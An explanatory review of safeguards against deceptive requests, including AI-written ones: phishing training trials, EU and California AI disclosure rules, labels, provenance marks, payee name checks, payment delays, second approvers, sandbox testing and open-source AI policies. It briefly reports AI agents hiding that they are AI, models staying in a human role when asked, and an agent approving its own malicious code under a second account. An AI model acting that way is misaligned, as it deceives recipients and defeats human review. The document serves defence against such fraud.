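More than half of the visits to the training page lasted under ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who received interactive training but never finished it. They may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think this isn't the whole explanation, because people who completed a non-interactive page did no better afterwards. But people had to answer every question to complete an interactive session and only had to press a button at the bottom of the page to complete a non-interactive one, so those who completed the interactive sessions may have been more diligent.

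### Why the results differ

The two large experiments can be compared by converting their odds ratios to *d* (the natural logarithm of the ratio multiplied by √3/π, or about 0.55). The odds of handing over a key were 2.83 times as high without training, which gives a *d* of about 0.57. The hospital result gives a *d* of about 0.06.

Part of the gap arises because the hospital showed its training only to people who clicked. About 10% had clicked by the end of the first month and 56% by the end of the eighth, so perhaps three in ten had seen the training page when a typical later email arrived. If they accounted for the whole 1.7-point benefit, their own click rate fell by about six points (1.7 ÷ 0.3), which is still much less than the 25 points in the key experiment.

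The hospital's control group also had some training, since everyone took the annual course and knew that the hospital sent simulated phishing emails. The Dutch experiments compared a recent reminder with no reminder, which leaves more room for improvement.

Reminders may account for most of training's effect. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which people who received training did no better than people who received only emails warning of consequences for failing the next test. An earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain's team found that trained people failed more often. Levine's truth-default theory would suggest that if training works mainly by reminding people that deception exists, its effect should fade as the reminder does.

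Reviews of the field find the same mixed results. *How effective are social engineering interventions?* (Bullée and Junger, 2020) combined 37 results from 19 studies covering 23,146 people. Some interventions were highly effective and others had no effect. Intensive training did better than light training, and narrowly focused training did better than broad training.

The measured effect of training also depends on how researchers define success. A meta-analysis of 69 studies, summarised by its researchers in *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs* (Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog), found an overall effect of *d* = 0.75. Most of those studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions. Studies that compared the behaviour of separate groups averaged 0.36, which was not significantly different from zero. Training appears to improve people's knowledge of what to do more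 than their behaviour.

Many studies have no control group either. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers and finds that the most common design tests the same people before and after training. One simulated email can attract 15 times as many clicks as another, so using an email that is easier to spot in the second test would make the training look successful.

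The advantage of narrow training may not carry over to requests from AI agents. People who have learned to recognise one pretext have little protection against an agent that writes a new one for each recipient. Training that focuses on the request, such as teaching staff never to lend a key, should work better because it applies whatever reason the agent gives.

### What the laws on disclosure require

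Disclosure laws are meant to help recipients by requiring that they be told when AI is involved. The main European rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes. Companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious to someone who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. People who use AI to create deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial.

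An agent that writes to strangers on its own should therefore disclose that it is an AI. But if a person asks a chatbot to draft an email and then sends it, the recipient is not interacting with the chatbot. On a plain reading, that email needs only the hidden mark, which the recipient won't see without software that detects it.

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). They postponed other parts of the Act, but the transparency duties still applied from 2 August, according to COBALT (2026), another law firm. Some providers had longer to meet the marking duty. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reported in May that negotiators had provisionally agreed to a deadline of 2 December, and BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported on that date that the duty had begun. The European Commission originally proposed the extra time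 only for systems on the market before August.

Some companies have begun to comply. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text written by Claude. But marks are harder to hide in text than in pictures. Copying the words removes any mark stored in the file, and a mark made of subtle patterns in word choice needs more text than a two-sentence request provides.

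California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers accounts whose posts are all or almost all automated. It would not cover an agent asking a volunteer to accept a change to free software, because that request involves neither a sale nor an election. Since January 2026, a separate California law has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled.

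### Whether labels reduce compliance

Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment in 2019 in which more than 6,200 customers received sales calls from people or voice chatbots. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers. When they disclosed it at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less caring.

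In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

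The difference may depend on whether people can leave before they hear the argument. The survey participants had agreed to read the message, so they saw the argument whatever the label said. A customer can hang up, and someone who gets an unsolicited email can delete it. A label might therefore protect people mainly by prompting them to leave early. It should do less for people who keep reading, which would fit the experiments in which participants followed advice from what they knew or suspected was an AI.

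### Agents that leave the label off

An AI agent that lies about why it is making a request can also lie about being an AI or leave out the label, so the people who most need the warning are the least likely to get it.

Labels on honest AI messages can raise the share of unlabelled messages that are deceptive. Suppose that of 100 messages, people write 60, honest AI agents write 30 and deceptive AI agents write 10. Without labels, 10% of the messages are deceptive. If every honest agent adds a label, 10 of the 70 unlabelled messages are deceptive, or about 14%. Recipients would be wrong to take a missing label as a sign of safety, because every deceptive message is unlabelled. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that when some false news headlines carried warnings, people became more likely to believe false headlines without them.

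Recipients can ask whether the sender is an AI, as the TaskRabbit worker did, but the answer depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Alex Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models playing professionals such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser. When asked where their expertise came from, the models disclosed that they were AI at rates from about 3% to 74%. Explicit permission to disclose this raised the average rate from about 24% to 66%, so the models evidently could often have disclosed it but stayed in role. Gressel and colleagues asked more directly, and none of the three commercial models they tested disclosed that it was an AI.

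Suppose half of all doubtful senders are machines and every human sender truthfully denies being one. If the machines admit it 74% of the time, a sender who denies it still has a 21% chance of being a machine (0.26 ÷ 1.26). If they admit it 3% of the time, the chance is 49%, and the recipient has learned almost nothing from the denial. A fraudster can choose the model and write its instructions, so it is safer to assume the lower rate. An admission is much more informative, because few people would falsely claim to be a machine.

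### Provenance marks and authentic content

Provenance marks record where a picture or recording came from and how someone has edited it. They could help a recipient check a photo attached to an appeal, but only if people respond sensibly when a mark is damaged or missing. Ashraf cites work by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that people distrust even authentic content more when its provenance information appears false or incomplete than when it has none.

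Kevin Feng and colleagues tested this in 2023 by showing 595 people in the US and UK images and videos on a mock social media feed. Provenance details often made people doubt deceptive content, as intended. But when the details were incomplete or invalid, some people also disbelieved honest content. Ordinary software can strip or break a mark when someone crops or forwards a picture, so an honest requester could be disbelieved without any attack. Ashraf predicts that fraudsters will also damage marks deliberately, to make people unsure what they can trust.

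Labels can have the same side effect. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by a person.

### AI-written requests and the cost to honest senders

Most trials of training count only how often people resist a deceptive request, so a course that taught people to refuse every request would get a perfect score. Few trials have tested a safeguard against AI-written requests, and fewer have also measured how much the safeguard harms honest senders.

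| Safeguard | Who or what wrote the test material | Effect on honest requests or content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflets before a visit or call | People | Not reported |
| Training after a phishing click | No use of AI reported | Not reported |
| Warning to shoppers | People | Not reported |
| Warnings to people playing secretaries | AI callers | Some people refused harmless requests |
| Disclosure at the start of a sales call | Chatbots with a fixed structure | Most sales of a real product were lost |
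| AI label on policy arguments | AI | No significant change in persuasion |
| AI label on headlines | People and AI | True headlines seemed less accurate |
| Provenance details | Images and videos, not requests | Some people disbelieved honest content |
| Asking whether the sender is an AI | AI | Not tested with a request |

The hospital's training prevented about 17 clicks per 1,000 phishing emails, but even a small increase in ignored genuine emails could outweigh that benefit. Suppose staff receive 100 genuine emails for every phishing email, and training makes them ignore one more genuine email in every 1,000. They would then miss 100 more genuine emails for every 17 clicks prevented. That might be worthwhile if a single click could expose thousands of medical records, but not if the missed emails were about patients.

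## Checks that do not rely on believing the reason

Training and labels still leave people to judge whether a request is genuine. An independent check gives them other evidence, such as the name on a bank account or what a piece of code does when it runs. The check helps if honest requesters usually pass it and dishonest ones usually fail, however convincing their stories are.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. In it, 100 of every 1,000 requests are dishonest, and 90% of honest requesters but only 30% of dishonest ones can give a plausible reason. AI then raises the share for dishonest requesters to 90%. In the last row of the table, the reason is replaced with a check that 95% of honest and 5% of dishonest requesters pass.

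| What the recipient relies on | Honest requesters who pass | Dishonest requesters who pass | Chance that one who passes is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plausible reason, without AI | 810 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 3.6% |
| A plausible reason, with AI | 810 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 10% |
| An independent check | 855 of 900 | 5 of 100 | 0.6% |

Once everyone can give a plausible reason, hearing one leaves the chance of dishonesty at its original 10%, as the cheap-talk account implies. The check remains useful because a better story doesn't help anyone pass it. But if dishonest requesters find a way to pass it as often as honest ones do, it becomes as useless as the reason.

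### Calling back on a known number

The simplest check is to end the conversation and contact the supposed sender using details found elsewhere. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* advises people in the UK to hang up when a caller claims to be from their bank and asks for money. They should then use the bank's public contact details or dial 159, an anti-scam phone line. The regulator adds that there is "no need to be polite", which is useful for anyone who finds it awkward to question a stranger's story.

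Experts advise checking a request by calling a known number, but no trial appears to have measured how much fraud this prevents. The logic is sound, since a fraudster can rarely answer the bank's own phone. The check fails if the requester supplies the number, as one AI caller in the phone experiment tried to do. Replying to an email from a stolen account has the same flaw, because the thief reads the reply.

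Calling back works only if the sender has an existing identity to check. If a stranger writes to say that they are ill and need help, there may be no known number to call.

### Matching a name to an account

In the UK, a service called Confirmation of Payee checks whether the name a payer enters matches the name on the account. Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* describes the eurozone's version, which banks there have had to use since October 2025. The payer's bank sends the name and account number the payer entered to the payee's bank, which compares them with its records. The payer sees the result before sending the money.

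According to the Payment Systems Regulator, the UK's Confirmation of Payee service covers more than 99% of payments made through Faster Payments, the country's main system for instant transfers, and completes over two million checks a day. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on* reports that claims for payments sent to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of all payments since the service began, and that losses from some types of fraud have fallen by 20% to 40%. The article's author helped build the service. The figures are also comparisons over time, so other changes may explain part of the improvement.

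Most mismatches don't prove fraud. Green and Abbott (2025), in *Confirmation of Payee*, describe 15,578 checks by Scottish public bodies. About one check in ten found no match, and in 12% of those cases the account did not exist. They estimate that roughly 5% of all checks, about half the number of mismatches, should lead to a fraud investigation. They don't say how many of those investigations would find fraud.

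People can also ignore the result. Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings* reports a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people, in which 8% admitted going ahead without further checks when the details didn't match exactly. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports that 68% of people surveyed in Latvia in February 2026 had noticed a name check when making a transfer, and half of those said such checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Some of those incorrect transfers were probably due to typing errors rather than fraud.

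A name check works best against someone who poses as a payee the payer already knows and supplies a different account number. It does little against a made-up person in need whose name matches a real account, because it checks who owns the account, not whether the need is real. Other identity checks have a similar gap. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) finds that strong authentication, which makes payers prove who they are, still works against the frauds it was meant to stop. But fraudsters increasingly manipulate the payers themselves, who can easily prove their identity.

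### Delaying a payment

A delay gives the payer time to think and the bank time to investigate. UK banks used to have until the end of the next business day to process or reject a payment. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to 72 more hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by a third party, according to CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)*. The UK Government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* says the aim is to give banks time to "break the spell" that fraudsters cast on their victims.

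Nobody appears to have measured the effect of this extra time on its own. The closest evidence comes from Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned. It examines a rule from the same month that makes banks reimburse eligible customers whom fraudsters have tricked into sending money. The evaluation does not cover the delay law or name checks, but the prospect of paying for scams led banks to hold suspicious payments more often and to have specialist staff talk to customers before the money left.

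The monthly value of these scams on Faster Payments was about 21% lower after the rule began than in 2023. Firms with the highest fraud rates beforehand saw the largest falls, which Frontier Economics takes as a sign that the rule helped. But unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, and the rule covered all firms at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved elsewhere. Losses from international payment scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

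UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports a 19% rise in such scams in 2025. It dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, while the evaluation dates it by when it happened and excludes scams reported more than six months later. Investment scams often take longer than that to come to light, so the 21% fall may not apply to them.

It is much better to stop a payment than to try to get it back. Banks that reimbursed customers under the new rule recovered only 16% of the money.

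### Asking someone who has not heard the story

American research on delays has a better comparison. In 2016, US states began to let financial advisers and brokers hold a suspicious withdrawal by an older client for 15 to 25 days and discuss it with a contact the client trusts. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) could compare states that had adopted them with states that had not.

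Monthly reports of financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation in the first year and 7% by the second. These percentages are small partly because the standard deviation is large, as counties differ greatly in how many reports they produce. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* puts the fall in the published version of the study at 15% of the average. Financial crimes against older people also fell in separate police data, so advisers had not just stopped filing reports. The effect was strongest where older people were more isolated.

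The laws allow both a delay and a call to the trusted person, so the study can't show which of them helped. An official in Alabama told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there involved contacting the trusted person, with a delay as the last resort. But the trusted person may be the one taking the money, so the laws allow advisers to contact that person but don't require it. In a sample of 1,051 cases that Carlin and colleagues cite, family members were suspects in 36%.

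Bank staff can play a similar role. AARP (2019), an organisation for older Americans, reports that its BankSafe pilot involved 1,816 employees of 82 financial institutions, and that over six months those who took the training saved customers an average of $865 each, compared with $70 for the others. Virginia Tech researchers, who compared the two groups, found that trained staff reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate of the others. Better reporting may explain part of the difference in savings, and a few large cases can skew an average. Even so, the twelvefold gap is far larger than the effect of training people to resist phishing emails.

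One likely reason is that the employee is not the target. A fraudster may have spent weeks winning a customer's trust, but the bank clerk is hearing the story for the first time, from the customer, and has no relationship with the fraudster to protect. An AI agent that tailors its reason to one recipient has the same difficulty when someone else has to approve the request.

Many organisations use this principle when they require two people to approve a large payment or a change to software. No field trial appears to have measured how well this works against deceptive requests. In theory, if each approver would accept one false request in five and they decide independently, both would accept only one in 25. If the second approver relies on the first's account of the request, the rate could stay close to one in five.

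The second approver must also be someone the requester neither chose nor controls. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the second "reviewer" of the malicious code was the same agent under another name. A project can prevent this by counting approvals only from people it has already appointed. The agent could create a new account in minutes, but it could not appoint that account as an approver.

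### Testing code in isolation

An isolated environment is a separate or simulated computer that holds no real passwords or private files. A reviewer runs the code there and watches what it does, such as whether it tries to download a second program. Sinan Can Demir's test worked this way, and the result did not depend on what the agent had told him through either of its accounts.

The evidence for this safeguard comes from cases like his rather than from trials that measure how often it catches malicious code. Malware can wait for a certain date or behave well when it detects a test. Code that is merely wrong, like the fix in the Fedora case, may also run without doing anything suspicious. Only tests of whether the program does its job will find that kind of fault.

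An environment's isolation also depends on what it is connected to. AISI reports that its agents never broke out of the simulated computers it used to contain them, but they could reach real people over the internet without doing so.

### Rules that settle the matter in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand who may ask for what, and how. If a help desk never resets passwords by email, an employee who gets such a request doesn't have to decide whether the sender is really locked out on the way to a funeral. This, too, is expert advice more than a tested finding. The appeal of a fixed rule is that refusing becomes impersonal and the requester has nothing to gain by arguing with the employee.

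Open-source software projects have written rules of this kind for AI contributions, mostly in 2026. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 policies, including 245 from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. It reports that 83.3% of the policies permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Most (67.3%) require close human involvement, such as a contributor who has tested the code and can explain it.

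The policies are stricter about conversation. 27.8% forbid AI-written comments, discussion or reviews, 13.9% permit them, and the rest don't address them. In its *Governance AI policy*, webpack objects to contributors passing a maintainer's feedback to a language model, because reading unreviewed AI output takes maintainers' time and energy. Linebender, another project, notes that maintainers feel pressure to give polished AI submissions the benefit of the doubt because they look as if someone put effort into them.

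Such rules are hard to enforce by detection, since few people can recognise a short AI-written comment. They may still help by giving a tired reviewer permission to stop reviewing. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions, including 91 threats to close proposals with little or no review, 39 bans on users and 26 bans on autonomous agents. One project labels suspicious proposals "maybe automated" and closes them after three days unless a real person responds.

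None of the ten kinds of measure limits how many times a contributor can reply to an objection, although such a limit would address the Fedora problem most directly. The careful reviewer in the earlier example had a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong justifications. Stopping the replies after two would reduce that chance to 19%. Some projects now ask for evidence instead of more argument, and one changed its policy to require proof that AI-assisted contributions work.

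Rules about who may ask for something depend on knowing who is asking. Fedora already had a policy that made human contributors responsible for their AI-assisted work, but as It's FOSS points out, the policy could not work as intended if someone had hijacked the contributor's account. Two related changes had already been released by the time developers reversed the incorrect fix. The episode revived a debate about requiring contributors to log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

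Nobody has shown that the new policies reduce bad contributions, or how many good contributors they drive away. Nine of the 188 measures restrict newcomers or outsiders, who can't build a record if no project lets them contribute. A ban on AI-written comments most affects people who are unsure of their English. *openclaw is spam like any other automated email* (2026) proposes letting them use AI to check their language, as long as a human presses "send" and takes responsibility for the words.

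### The cost to people whose need is real

In the invented example, the check stops 95 dishonest requests and 45 honest ones, so almost a third of the requests it stops are honest. If only 1% of requests were dishonest, the same check would stop about five honest requests for every dishonest one. A failed check therefore justifies asking for a different check, but it is often too little evidence to accuse someone of fraud.

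The number of honest payments the UK's controls delay is unknown, because banks gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on payments held or false alarms. Banks told the evaluators that holding a company's payment could stop it from paying its staff. A consumer group described the serious hardship a frozen account caused a customer who could barely leave home and depended on online banking. ITV's *Bank payments could be delayed by three days* (2024) reports that, under the 72-hour rule, banks must tell customers about a delay and compensate them for any interest or late fees it causes, though this doesn't help someone who needed the money for food that evening.

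These drawbacks are a reason to save slow checks for requests that could do serious or permanent harm, and to offer more than one way to pass. Someone who can't take a call may be able to name a relative the recipient already knows. Sometimes the recipient can help without knowing whether the story is true. The TaskRabbit worker could have suggested asking the website for a puzzle that doesn't require sight, which a client with poor eyesight would need next time anyway.
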